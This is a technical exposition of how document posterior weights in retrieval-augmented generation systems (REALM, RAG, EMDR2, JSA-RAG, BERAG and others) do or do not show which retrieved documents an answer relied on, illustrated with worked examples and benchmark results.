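The best argument for the posterior is that it remains correct in all of these examples. It is exactly the document's share of the probability of the token just written and, in BERAG, of everything written so far. As an account of how the system calculated that probability, it is complete and accurate, which is true of very few explanations of a neural network.

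Statisticians have long read such weights this way. The textbook chapter *Mixture Models and EM*, which covers models that average several components, describes a component's posterior as the "responsibility" that the component takes for explaining an observation.

The posterior also gives a definite answer when two sources state the same fact, which removal can't do. Yuan and colleagues point out that covering one source, the other or both won't show which one the model used. In an ensemble with two copies, 49% of the probability came through each copy's run. Publishers dividing a payment among sources might well prefer this measure to the leave-one-out effect, which would give each copy very little because the other exists.

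Christensen uses political donations to distinguish a donor's share of a candidate's funds from how crucial the donor was. A donor who gave most of the money may not have been crucial if the candidate had plenty from others. The posterior is like the donor's share. Reporting it is not false, but a reader who wants to know whether the answer would have changed without a document needs a different measure.

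The word "responsibility" can suggest more than a share, however. The textbook chapter describes a procedure that picks one component at random, according to the priors, and then generates a value from that component alone. If a RAG system picked one document this way and wrote the answer from it, a posterior of 0.9 would be the probability that it had picked that document, and "the answer probably came from this document" would be literally true. An ensemble that averages its runs uses every run for every token instead of picking one document. When the system also always writes the most probable token, as BERAG does in its main experiments, there is no hidden choice whose probability the posterior could give.

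Even if a system did pick one document, the posterior would identify the run without explaining where that run's probability came from. It may come from a sentence in the document, from the model's parametric knowledge, or from a mixture of the two in which the document only cues recall. The ensemble separates the documents' contributions from one another but not from that of the model's parametric knowledge.

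The simplest demonstration uses a list with only one document, whose posterior is always 1. Chen and colleagues tested BERAG this way on Encyclopedic-VQA, a set of questions about pictures whose answers require facts from Wikipedia. The retrieved document was the labelled source for 39.5% of the questions, but two versions of BERAG scored 50.4% and 50.6%. So on at least roughly a tenth of the questions, BERAG was right without the labelled source, even though the document it was given had all the weight. Chen and colleagues attribute scores above the retrieval rate to parametric knowledge. Some of the retrieved documents that weren't the labelled source may also have contained the answer, but the posterior would be 1 either way.

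REALM had the same problem. After training it, Guu and colleagues replaced its Wikipedia passages with a newer version. One test sentence left out the surname of a "Jennifer" who had founded the production company Excellent Cadaver. With the newer version, the system could retrieve a page created in 2019, and "Lawrence" became its top prediction. But when the missing word was the name of the British prime minister, it answered "Thatcher" with both versions. Guu and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had memorised the name, perhaps because Wikipedia mentions her so often. They don't show which passages the system retrieved, so the name may also have come from one of those. Either way, REALM's weights on the candidate passages would have added up to one.

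For question answering, REALM changed the design to limit the role of memory. The system had to choose its answer from the words of a retrieved passage, so a passage that didn't contain the answer gave it a probability of zero and received a posterior of zero. A positive weight therefore guarantees that the answer appears in the document, but not that the document supports it. In the earlier example about the capital of Germany, a model that already knows the answer could select "Berlin" from the nightlife guide, which never identifies it as the capital. In systems that generate their answers freely, including RAG and BERAG, a positive weight doesn't even guarantee that the answer appears in the document.

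Adding a null document doesn't solve the problem, because its weight doesn't measure how much of the answer came from memory. Suppose the list consists of the encyclopedia entry and a null document, each with a prior of 0.5, and the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.97 with either one. Each receives a posterior of 0.5, but this doesn't mean that half of the answer came from memory. The model could also have answered from memory when it had the entry, and removing the entry wouldn't change the probability of "Berlin". BERAG has a variant with an empty document, whose weight needs the same caution.

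Removing a passage can also understate its role when the model already knows what the passage says. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), Trinh, Zhu and Szyller consider a passage that correctly describes a command in an old version of a programming library. If the model also learned the command in training, removing the passage barely changes the answer, so methods based on removal may score the passage near zero even though it supports the answer. They gave models a mix of passages, some from a collection the models had been further trained on and some from a collection the models had never seen. None of the four attribution methods they tested gave scores that reliably distinguished the two kinds.

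Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, but whether they are depends on what the score is used for. A score near zero correctly measures what would happen without the passage. It is wrong only if someone uses it to decide whether the passage supports the answer. Their result does show that a low leave-one-out effect isn't enough to tell a useless document from a useful one that the model could do without.

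*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a survey of one group's research, describes how and when models use or ignore the documents they receive as "still poorly understood". The probabilities an ensemble assigns to its original answer can't show whether the model used a document. If the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.97 both with and without the encyclopedia entry, it may have read the answer in the entry or recalled it, and every weight and leave-one-out effect would be the same in either case. Changing the entry to name a different city would at least show whether the run with that entry follows it when it conflicts with the model's memory.

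## Posteriors computed apart from the answer: Hindsight, EMDR2 and JSA-RAG

REALM and RAG train the retriever with the same document priors and likelihoods that they average to produce an answer, so a document's posterior is exactly its share of that calculation. Several later systems kept the posterior as a training signal but produced their answers in other ways. They can still compute a probability for each document given the answer, and it would look just like the weights discussed so far. But it comes from a separate calculation, so it no longer measures the document's share of the calculation that produced the answer.

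### Hindsight: a retriever that has seen the answer

*Hindsight* (Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues, 2021) deals with open-ended tasks such as conversation. If someone mentions pasta, many Wikipedia passages could lead to a good reply, but the training data contain only one reply, which its human writer based on a single passage. A retriever can't identify that passage from the conversation alone. *Hindsight* therefore trains a second retriever, the guide, which searches for passages that match both the conversation and the reply. The guide's choices help train the ordinary retriever and the generator. The finished system doesn't use the guide, because a new conversation has no reply yet.

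Training maximises

E[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(Q ‖ P(z | x))

where Q is the guide's probability distribution over passages and E is the average over passages drawn from it. This first part rewards the generator for making the reply probable when it has the guide's passages. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, so the second part draws the retriever and the guide together. By a standard result, the whole expression falls short of log P(y | x) by exactly the divergence between Q and the document posterior. Training therefore pushes the guide towards the posterior, but the guide need not reach it, since it scores passages by comparing texts and never runs the generator.

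Two of the datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia (conversations) and MS MARCO NLGen (questions with full-sentence answers), record which passage the human writer used. The table shows how often each retriever found that passage.

| Dataset | Position of the recorded passage | Ordinary retriever | Guide, given the human-written output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | First | 41.1% | 72.4% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Top ten | 63.9% | 88.4% |
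| MS MARCO NLGen | First | 21.2% | 56.7% |
| MS MARCO NLGen | Top ten | 54.4% | 86.2% |

The guide is much better at this. In a sense it solves an attribution problem, because it uses what a person wrote to identify the passage that person had consulted. But the generator wrote none of the text in this test, and replacing it with a different model after training would leave every number in the table unchanged. The figures therefore can't show which passage the generator uses.

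The same problem would arise if the guide searched for the source of the generator's own answers. Given the question about the capital of Germany and the answer "Berlin", it would probably rank the encyclopedia entry first whether the generator had copied the name from the entry or recalled it from training, because the guide's inputs are the same in both cases. A system can also produce a post-rationalized citation this way, by searching for a matching passage after the answer exists.

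To study the generator, Paranjape and colleagues gave it one passage at a time and counted how many of the passage's less common words appeared in its output, excluding words already in the conversation. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the overlap score with the top passage was 20.8 for their generator and 17.5 for one trained with RAG's method. These scores are better evidence about whether a generator uses a passage than the retrieval figures are, although a generator can also produce some of those words from memory.

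### EMDR2: reading together, scoring separately

*End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever* (Sachan, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) introduced EMDR2, whose answering model can combine documents. The model's encoder converts each of 50 retrieved documents into vectors separately, and its decoder writes the answer using the vectors from all 50. This design, called Fusion-in-Decoder, differs from plain concatenation only in that the documents don't interact until the decoder. EMDR2 answered 52.5% of the Natural Questions test set correctly, compared with 44.5% for RAG-Sequence, which also had 50 documents. The systems differ in other ways too, so combining documents may not account for the whole gap.

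Joint reading makes the posterior hard to compute. What produced the answer is now a set of documents, and there are far too many possible sets of 50 among 21 million passages to compare. Sachan and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that each document contributes independently. They ran the same model again with one document at a time and applied Bayes' rule to the resulting likelihoods. The training objective contains both kinds of run:

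log P(y | x, z₁…z_K) + log Σₖ P(y | x, zₖ) · P(zₖ | x)

The left term trains the model to answer from all the documents. The right term trains the retriever, and differentiating it again gives REALM's factor, the posterior minus the prior. Sachan and colleagues prevented this term from changing the answering model. The model is therefore never trained to answer from a single document, although its single-document probabilities determine the posterior.

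This trains a retriever very well. On Natural Questions, it raised the share of questions with the answer in the top 50 passages from 66.4% to 86.3%. But the posterior has no mathematical link to the joint model's answer. In a document ensemble, the answer's probability is a weighted average of the single-document probabilities, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. The joint model's probability can be far above or below all of them. The leave-one-out formula depends on that average, so it doesn't apply to the joint model.

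In one variant, Sachan and colleagues gave every document the same prior and called the remaining quantity the document's "contribution" to the answer. The quotation marks are justified, because the quantity measures how probable the answer would be if the model had only that document.

### An answer that needs two documents

Suppose someone asks how many years after a town's museum its library opened. One retrieved page gives 1931 as the museum's opening year, another gives 1948 as the library's, and the third is a bus timetable that mentions route 17. Each page has a prior of one third. A joint model subtracts one year from the other and gives "17" a probability of 0.90. Given only one page, it has to guess. The numbers in the table are invented.

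| Document | Probability of "17" with this document alone | Posterior | Joint model's probability of "17" without this document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum page | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Library page | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Bus timetable | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The timetable has half the weight, yet removing it does not change the answer's probability. Removing either of the other pages makes the answer thirty times less probable. The posterior is just as misleading as a training signal, because REALM's factor is +0.17 for the timetable and −0.08 for each page needed for the answer. Without the coincidence of the bus route, each document would have a likelihood of 0.02 and a posterior equal to its prior, as if all three were useless.

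No choice of priors would fix this, because the answer depends on the two pages together and the calculation never includes a run with both. Dividing by the total also hides a sign that the model combined documents. The highest single-document probability is 0.04, while the joint model's is 0.90. Someone who kept the unnormalised likelihoods could see this large gap, but they still wouldn't know which documents the model combined.

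A document ensemble with the same three pages would give "17" a probability of about 0.03 and would probably choose a worse answer, but its posterior would still accurately describe its calculation. EMDR2's design produces the right answer here, with weights that don't accurately describe how it was computed.

Questions like this are common enough to have their own datasets. A question in *HotpotQA* typically needs two Wikipedia passages, one of which often identifies the person or thing that the other describes. *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) gives a HotpotQA example in which one passage looks useless until the reader has seen the other. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier training methods for scoring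 each passage independently. Its method removes random groups of passages from the joint input and estimates each passage's effect from the changes in the correct answer's score. In the museum and library example, this would give the two pages equal, positive scores and the timetable a score near zero. The problem is still open, and *Retrieving Complementary Evidence for Multi-Hop RAG with Semantic Gain Graphs* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tries having a language model judge in advance what each passage adds to its neighbours.

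### When separate runs can combine documents

The example depends on the answer being a single number. If a system writes "The museum opened in 1931 and the library in 1948, so 17 years", each page can supply its own year. Every run has both years in the text written so far, so even the run with the timetable can do the subtraction.

In *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Corallo and Papotti (2026) built a system that uses this. It runs the model once per document and once with no document. It then adjusts each document's token scores by subtracting part of the no-document scores and adding a bonus for how well the document matches the question. The system picks the token with the highest score from any document and adds it to every run. In one HotpotQA question they traced, the system first followed the passage that named the linking person or thing,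 then switched to the passage with the answer.

Taking the highest score worked better than a weighted average on HotpotQA, where it got 64% of answers correct compared with 56%. Corallo and Papotti suggest that taking the highest score lets one document determine a token without agreement from the others. With three equal priors, an average would give "1931" a probability of only about 0.3 even if the museum page made it nearly certain. On Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, averaging did slightly better, 87% to 85%.

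A record of which document won at each token would describe how this system wrote its answer, because the winning documents' scores selected the tokens. The record would be less informative at "17", where all the runs might agree and any of them could win. The peaks at the two years would be more informative, as are those at the first words of the titles in the Hemingway clue.

### Do single-document runs predict the joint model at all?

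The museum and library example shows only that a posterior from separate runs can be badly wrong about a joint model. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, provide some evidence in favour of using separate runs. Their method runs a model on each retrieved document separately, checks each answer against the correct one, and uses the results to score the whole list. Those scores correlated fairly well with how a Fusion-in-Decoder model performed when it read all 50 documents. On Natural Questions, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation whose maximum is 1, was 0.53, compared with 0.22 for scores based on human relevance labels. On HotpotQA it was 0.63, compared with 0.14.

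So running a model on one document at a time can predict a joint model's success better than relevance labels do, even on a dataset designed to require two documents. Part of the advantage may come from the labels being coarse, since they counted every passage on a relevant page as relevant. The correlation also weakened as the number of documents grew, which Salemi and Zamani attribute to the joint model using information from all of them. More importantly, the test measured how well a method predicts whether a list of documents leads to a correct answer. A method could do that well and still pick the wrong document as the source of a particular answer.

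Training results can't settle the matter either. *Atlas*, which also uses Fusion-in-Decoder, compares EMDR2's signal with its own leave-one-out signal. It notes that the leave-one-out signal is closer to how the model normally works, because the model still reads all but one of the documents. But after fine-tuning on 64 examples per task, the average scores on three tasks were 43.3 with EMDR2's signal and 43.7 with leave-one-out, and *Atlas* reports no systematic difference among the four signals it tested. A retriever kept fixed during the initial joint training scored 42.2, so the comparison was probably too insensitive to show which signal describes the model better.

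### JSA-RAG: accepting or rejecting the guide's proposals

JSA-RAG, which Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, also trains a posterior retriever on the question and answer together. Unlike Hindsight, it checks this retriever's proposals against the generator. For each proposed passage h, it computes

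w(h) = P(h | x) · P(y | x, h) / Q(h | x, y)

The numerator is the prior times the likelihood, and Q is the posterior retriever's probability of proposing the passage. If w is at least as high for the new passage as for the current one, the system accepts the new passage. If w is lower, the system accepts the new passage with probability equal to its w divided by the current one's, and otherwise keeps the current one. After several rounds, it trains both retrievers and the generator on the resulting passages as if they were correct labels.

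In the earlier example about Sunday hours, the prior times the likelihood was 0.36 for the notice and 0.12 for the guidebook. Suppose the posterior retriever proposes each half the time, so that w is 0.72 for the notice and 0.24 for the guidebook. The system always accepts a move to the notice but accepts a move from the notice to the guidebook only one time in three. In the long run it spends 75% of its rounds on the notice, which is the notice's posterior. The accept-or-reject step therefore corrects a posterior retriever that only matches words, provided there are enough rounds and every plausible passage has some chance of being proposed.

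Cao and colleagues report that JSA-RAG answered 51.1% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 50.5% for RAG's training method and 49.0% for a method closely related to Hindsight. On TriviaQA, another question set, the figures were 75.2%, 72.8% and 72.3%.

JSA-RAG does not use the posterior when it answers a question. It fetches ten passages with the ordinary retriever, writes a candidate answer from each one separately, and multiplies each candidate's probability by its passage's prior. It returns the candidate with the highest product. We therefore know which passage the generator had when it wrote the answer, without computing a posterior. A posterior could even obscure this, because two identical passages might each receive 0.49 although the system wrote the answer from only one of them.

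Even an exact posterior can therefore misdescribe how a system produced its answer. It is guaranteed to explain the answer only if the system produced that answer by averaging the same predictions with the same weights. Otherwise, it is a hypothesis about the answering model that needs to be tested on that model. Cao and colleagues also trained a version of their generator on ten concatenated passages, which raised its score on Natural Questions to 52.4%. The posterior retriever and the accepted passages would not show which of the ten passages that version's answer depended on, because both come from training in which the generator received one passage at a time.

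## BERAG: a system that updates document weights as it writes

BERAG recomputes the posterior weights of the documents after each token it writes, and the new weights determine how much each document counts towards the next token. JSA-RAG, in contrast, uses posteriors only in training, not when it answers questions.

Chen and colleagues built BERAG mainly for visual question answering, in which someone asks about a picture and the answer usually depends on retrieved documents. BERAG uses a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts pictures.

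### The algorithm

A retriever first fetches K documents. BERAG then runs the model on each document separately, together with the picture and the question. A small two-layer network turns the model's vector at the end of the user's message into a score for that document, and a softmax converts the K scores into document priors. The retriever's own scores don't affect these priors. RAG and REALM turn the question and the document into vectors separately and then compare them, whereas BERAG's score comes from a model that has processed the two together.

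The system then repeats four steps until the answer is complete:

1. Average the next-token probabilities from the K runs, using the current document weights.
2. Write the token with the highest average.
3. Update the weights by Bayes' rule.
4. Add the token to every run.

If wₖ is the current weight of document k and pₖ is the probability that its run gave to the token just written, the new weight is

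wₖ′ = wₖ · pₖ / Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ

The denominator is the average from the first step. The system doesn't need to go back over the earlier text because the current weights summarise it.

Suppose someone submits a photograph of a lighthouse and asks when it was built. The retriever returns an article about this lighthouse, one about a neighbouring lighthouse and one about the nearest village, with priors of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The system writes "Completed in 1867". The table uses invented numbers to show how the weights change with each token, and compares them with the weights in RAG-Token, which starts again from the priors at every token. Each set of weights lists the articles in the order above.

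| Token | Probability given each article | BERAG's average | BERAG's weights afterwards | RAG-Token's weights at this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Completed" | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67, 0.20, 0.13 | 0.67, 0.20, 0.13 |
| "in" | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67, 0.20, 0.13 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| "1867" | 0.90, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.04 |

The weights change most at the year, as one would hope. But the first article's weight had already risen by 0.17 at "Completed", perhaps only because it uses that word where the others use "built".

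### One document for the whole answer

Lewis and colleagues generated complete candidate answers for RAG-Sequence because its probability doesn't break into conventional steps, one per token. With fixed weights it can't, but with BERAG's updated weights it can. At any point, a document's weight is its prior times the probability its run gave to the text so far, divided by the total of these products over all documents. The average for the next token is therefore the new total divided by the old one. Multiplying the averages for all the tokens cancels every total except the last, which is

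Σₖ P(zₖ | x) · P(y | x, zₖ)

This is RAG-Sequence's formula, so BERAG gives any answer the same probability as RAG-Sequence does, given the same priors and model. BERAG may not find the most probable answer, though, because it commits to one token at a time.

BERAG also shares RAG-Sequence's difficulty with answers that combine documents. In the earlier example, one page gives a museum's opening time (ten) and another gives its closing time (five). BERAG gives "ten" a probability of 0.5, after which the first page has 90% of the weight. The model gives "five" a probability of only 0.1 when it reads that page and 0.9 when it reads the other, so the weighted probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The full answer therefore has a probability of 0.09, the same as under RAG-Sequence, compared with 0.25 under RAG-Token.

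BERAG's weights give the probability that each document accounts for everything written so far, assuming that a single document does. This assumption is reasonable for the lighthouse but not for the museum hours, because each page accounts for half of that answer.

Before BERAG, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) derived the same update rule in *RetGen*, for a system that writes conversational replies and continues scientific abstracts. They multiply each document's prior by the probability of the text so far given that document, then divide by the text's average probability over all the documents, which gives the same weight as BERAG.

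Two years earlier, *Domain Adaptive Inference for Neural Machine Translation* (Saunders, Stahlberg and colleagues, 2019) used the rule to combine translation models trained on different kinds of text. Saunders and colleagues adapted the rule from a 2011 speech recognition method so that a system could find suitable weights when the kind of input text was unknown. Bill Byrne worked on both this system and BERAG.

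Their system also shows that an ensemble need not assume a single source. The simplest version assigned one model to each kind of text, just as each of BERAG's hypotheses has one document. Another version assigned each kind of text its own blend of models and updated the probabilities of the blends. On English–German news, equal weights scored 21.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The simplest version scored 32.7 and the blends 38.0. The gain was much smaller on most of the other test sets, and on one the blends did very slightly worse. A document ensemble could also include hypotheses in which the answer draws on two documents, but it would then be harder to tell from the weights which source the answer relied on.

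### Training with BEFT

BERAG needs its own training method, Bayesian Ensemble Fine-Tuning (BEFT). For each training question, BEFT minimises

−log Σₖ P(zₖ | x) · P(y | x, zₖ)

where y is the correct answer. The loss is low when the whole ensemble makes that answer probable. It contains no label for which document is relevant, so the system has to learn this from how well each document predicts the answer.

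Chen and colleagues explain how this happens by comparing the training signals for two documents at a given token. Training can make the token more probable either by shifting weight towards a document whose run already predicts it or by making a document's run predict it better. The first signal is scaled by the probability that each document's run gives to the token, so if one document makes the token three times as likely as the other does, training pushes its posterior up three times as strongly. The second is scaled by the current weights, so the model learns mostly from the runs with the documents it already favours. They then show that training raises a document's posterior by raising its prior. Over many questions, the model should therefore learn to give high priors to the kind of document that predicts correct answers.

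The gradient is simpler for the answer as a whole. Training changes a document's score in proportion to its posterior minus its prior, as in REALM, and trains each document's run in proportion to its posterior. Suppose two documents have equal priors, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 with the first document and 0.2 with the second. Their posteriors are then 0.75 and 0.25, so the first document's run gets three quarters of the training weight.

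This can reinforce itself, because the favoured document's run improves most and the same document may then have a still higher posterior the next time. Chen and colleagues state that this helps only if the relevant document makes the correct answer more likely than the other documents do. As in REALM, the scores receive little signal if the model can already produce the answer without the documents, and an irrelevant document's score rises if that document happens to make the answer more likely.

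The loss doesn't use relevance labels, but the standard training data depend on them. Chen and colleagues trained with two documents per question, one of them correct, so someone had to know which document was correct to build each list, even though the model wasn't told. This setup also makes the condition above more likely to hold, because the list always includes a document that should support the answer. A real retrieval list may contain 50 documents, and several may repeat the answer or none may contain it. The softmax can handle a list of any length, but this training gives the model no practice with lists where every document is useless.

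Some of Chen and colleagues' experiments depart from this recipe. For SlideVQA, a set of questions about presentation slides, they trained with four slides at a time. They also tried adding a second loss that trains the score directly on labels for relevant and irrelevant documents, which improved the priors' ranking of documents but made the answers slightly worse. In another variant, they used this second loss and replaced the correct document with an empty one in half of the examples, to train the model to signal failed retrieval by giving the empty document the highest weight.

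The training also ties the priors closely to the answering model. Chen and colleagues trained the small scoring network with steps a hundred times smaller than the answering model's, because larger steps made training unstable and hurt performance. Most of what the system learns about choosing documents is therefore probably in the answering model's vectors, which also determine its answers. The weights may still be unfaithful, but unlike those from Hindsight's guide, they don't come from a separate program that has never run the generator.

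### When the weights stay still

In the lighthouse example, "in" was equally probable under all three articles, so it gave no evidence for one over another. BERAG's weights therefore didn't change, while RAG-Token's returned to the priors. A heat map of RAG-Token's weights would show a dip at "in", but BERAG's would show the first article steady at two thirds.

The difference matters most when the model finishes something from memory, as with the titles in the Hemingway clue. BERAG's weight on the document that started a title would stay high until the title ended, and a reader could easily mistake the unbroken band on the heat map for continued reliance on that document.

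BERAG's weights still contain the information needed to avoid this mistake, in their changes from one token to the next. The leave-one-out formula from the REALM section also works one token at a time. If a document's weight is w before a token and w′ after it, removing the document from the list at the start, while keeping the text fixed, would have lowered the log-probability of that token by

log[(1 − w) / (1 − w′)]

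A negative value means that the log-probability would have risen. These effects add up to the leave-one-out effect for the whole answer, because each w′ is the next token's w and the terms in between cancel. In the lighthouse example, the first article's ratios are 1.5 at "Completed", 1 at "in" and about 8.9 at "1867". Their product is about 13.4, so without the article the full answer would have been about 13 times less probable, mostly because of the year. Chen and colleagues' heat maps show the prior in the first column and the updated weights after it, so a reader with the underlying numbers could calculate these effects. The colours alone show the level of each weight more clearly than its changes.

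### How small differences compound

Carrying the weights forward also lets slight preferences accumulate. For two documents, the update rule becomes a sum:

log(w₁ / w₂) = log(prior₁ / prior₂) + Σ log(p₁ / p₂)

where the sum runs over the tokens written so far. Suppose two documents have equal priors and the first makes every token 1.2 times as likely as the second does. One token moves its weight only from 0.50 to 0.55. The table shows what happens over longer texts, and for a ratio of only 1.05.

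| Tokens written | Weight if each token is 1.05 times as likely | Weight if each token is 1.2 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.99 | More than 0.999 |

A document can gain weight through its style as well as its facts. Both documents might state that the lighthouse dates from 1867, while only the first resembles the answer in wording, spelling or level of formality. If one document makes a single year nine times as likely as the other does, its weight rises from 0.50 to 0.90. Twelve tokens that are each 1.2 times as likely under that document raise its weight by about the same amount.

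Saunders and colleagues show weights responding to vocabulary in a real system that combines a general news model and a biomedical model to translate a biomedical sentence. The weights stay even until specifically biomedical words appear, and then the biomedical model dominates. This is desirable in translation, where the model that is best at that kind of language should get the most weight. But a person asking where a fact came from doesn't want the answer to depend on which document uses similar words.

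The posterior is correct in such a case. With a ratio of 1.2 over 20 tokens, removing the first document would make that exact text about 20 times less probable. But without that document, the system would probably still write the same year in a slightly different sentence. A leave-one-out effect calculated for the fixed text has the same weakness, because it also counts every word. A test of where the fact came from has to focus on the tokens that state it, or remove the document, let the system write a new answer, and check whether the fact is still there.

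Zhang and colleagues saw weights become concentrated in RetGen. In their example, a reply to a comment about the title of *Iron Man 3* mentions Shane Black. The weights of the four documents are fairly even at first, but once the reply becomes more specific, the first two documents have almost all of the weight. Zhang and colleagues describe it as typical for the system to reinforce one or two documents "by looking at its own existing generation", and they see this as an advantage because it limits the influence of irrelevant documents. We would also expect this pattern if those documents were the source, so concentration alone can't distinguish a document that supplied the facts from one that merely had an early lead or a similar style.

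The early lead matters because, when BERAG answers a question, it updates its weights on words that it chose using those same weights, so the text isn't independent evidence about the documents. In training, a person has supplied the answer, and the posterior shows which document predicts it best. Suppose document A has a weight of 0.6 and gives "1867" a probability of 0.9 and "1871" a probability of 0.1, while document B has a weight of 0.4 and the reverse probabilities. The weighted average for "1867" is 0.58, so the system writes it, and A's weight rises to 0.93 without any new evidence about either document.

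If the system instead picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, it would write "1871" 42% of the time, and A's weight would then fall to 0.14. On average, A's weight would stay at exactly 0.6. Always writing the most probable token removes the outcome in which A's weight falls. The 0.93 is still A's correct share of the probability of "1867", but it should not be read as 93% confidence that A is the better source.

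BERAG has an option that speeds up generation by dropping low-weight documents, which can permanently exclude a document that falls behind early. After each token, it keeps only the smallest set of documents whose combined weight exceeds 1 − 1/(2K), where K is the number of documents. With 50 documents, the threshold is 0.99, so only documents with very little weight are dropped. With two documents, it is 0.75. If both started with equal weight and the first made each token 1.2 times as likely as the second did, the second would be dropped after seven tokens, even if it contained a fact that the answer needed later.

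Most of BERAG's published tests involve short answers, such as a number, a name or a date, which leave little room for slight preferences to accumulate. This buildup is a greater concern when someone uses the weights to explain a paragraph.

### Ensembles with other weights

Other document ensembles choose their weights by different rules, so similar-looking weights can mean quite different things. In *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024) weight each document by how certain the model is when it reads that document. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is low when most of the probability falls on a few tokens. If Hₖ is the entropy of the next-token prediction from document k, the document's weight is proportional to e^(−Hₖ/τ), where a smaller τ concentrates more weight on the documents with the lowest entropy. The method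 needs no training and recomputes the weights from scratch at every token.

Qiu and colleagues chose entropy because they found retriever scores unreliable when they surrounded a passage that contained the answer with similar passages that didn't. The retriever rated the right passage as more similar to the question than the distracting ones in only about 57% of cases, and weighting by its scores worked no better than weighting the passages equally. The model's first prediction was generally more certain (lower in entropy) with the right passage than with a distracting one.

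Certainty is useful for choosing documents, but it doesn't show whether a document supported what the system wrote. Suppose document A gives "1871" a probability of 0.85 and "1867" 0.15, while B and C each give "1867" a probability of 0.8 and "1871" 0.2. With τ = 0.25, a value that Qiu and colleagues used for one of their models, A has a weight of 0.41 and the others 0.30 each. The system writes "1867", but A has the highest weight at that token despite giving "1867" the lowest probability. BERAG, starting from equal weights, would also write "1867", but it would then lower A's weight to 0.09 and raise the others to 0.46 each.

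Qiu and colleagues' method also averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. A weight of 0.41 is then an exponent and no longer means that 41% of the token's probability came through that document. One run that gives a token almost no probability can make that token very unlikely overall, even if the run has a modest weight. Their full method also subtracts part of what the model predicts without any documents, to reduce the influence of parametric knowledge. Qiu and colleagues report that averaging the probabilities directly performed about as well as averaging their logarithms, so the choice may matter little for accuracy, even though it affects whether the weights can be interpreted as shares.

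For visual questions, *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) also works without training. It weights each document's token scores by the document's relevance to the question, to amplify relevant documents and counteract irrelevant ones. The weights estimate relevance. They can show which documents the system favoured, but they aren't posteriors and don't measure how well a document predicted the answer.

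### Which models the weights describe

BERAG's weights have a clearer meaning than these because the same probabilities determine both the text and the update. This applies only to BERAG itself. Chen and colleagues found that models need BEFT before they produce useful answers with BERAG, and list this as a limitation. This is presumably partly because the scoring network starts untrained. They reduce the computing resources needed by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, but a developer still needs suitable questions and answers, and access to the model's parameters.

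Fine-tuning also changes the model. If a developer converts an existing system to BERAG to explain its answers, the weights will explain the converted system's answers, which may differ from the original ones.

The weights also don't describe a model that reads all the documents together. Even if such a model wrote "1867" too, BERAG's 0.96 would be only a guess about which document that model relied on, just as EMDR2's posterior was only a guess about its joint reader.

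## What BERAG's experiments show about its document weights

Chen and colleagues mostly measured how often BERAG answers correctly. On Encyclopedic-VQA, one version scored 50.4% with one retrieved document and 70.3% with 50. The same base model trained on concatenated documents peaked at 61.5% with 15 documents and got worse with more. BERAG's model didn't change with the number of documents, so the extra documents must have caused its improvement. Like the 2020 experiment that swapped two versions of Wikipedia, this is good evidence of counterfactual reliance on the documents as a group, but it doesn't show which document changed any particular answer.

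A search task from the MMNeedle benchmark gives similar evidence. The system receives ten panels of small pictures and a caption, and must state which panel contains the matching picture and where. A model can't know this from training, so it needs the panels to answer reliably. BERAG scored 86.8% when each panel had four pictures and 41.4% when it had sixteen, compared with 81.8% and 26.9% for GPT-4o. The task would suit a test of the weights, because a correct answer includes the panel it came from, but Chen and colleagues report only accuracy for it.

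### Finding the labelled documents

The clearest results about BERAG's weights concern relevance. *Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) records which Wikipedia section supports each answer in its dataset, so researchers can check whether a system ranks the right source first. BERAG's retriever did so for 39.5% of the questions. When Chen and colleagues reordered its top 50 documents by BERAG's priors, the figure rose to 59.7%. The labelled document was among those 50 for only 84.4% of the questions, so the priors ranked it first in about 71% of the cases where they could have. On InfoSeek, another set of questions about pictures, reordering raised the share of questions with the right source ranked first from 13.1% to 51.2%.

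This is strong evidence that the priors track relevance, but not that they show what an answer relied on, because the system computes them before it writes anything. A document's prior would be the same whether the model then answered from that document, from another one or from memory.

The score for SlideVQA looks more like evidence about answers. In this task (Tanaka, Nishida and colleagues, 2023, *SlideVQA*), a system receives a presentation of 20 slides and has to answer a question and select the slides that contain the evidence. A selection counts only if it matches the labelled slides exactly. BERAG selected the right slides for 90.4% of the questions and gave exactly the right answer to 69.6%. The best earlier results that Chen and colleagues list are 75.0% for slides and 63.2% for answers, from different systems. People score 97.7% and 89.8%. BERAG's training for this task used the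 dataset's relevance labels.

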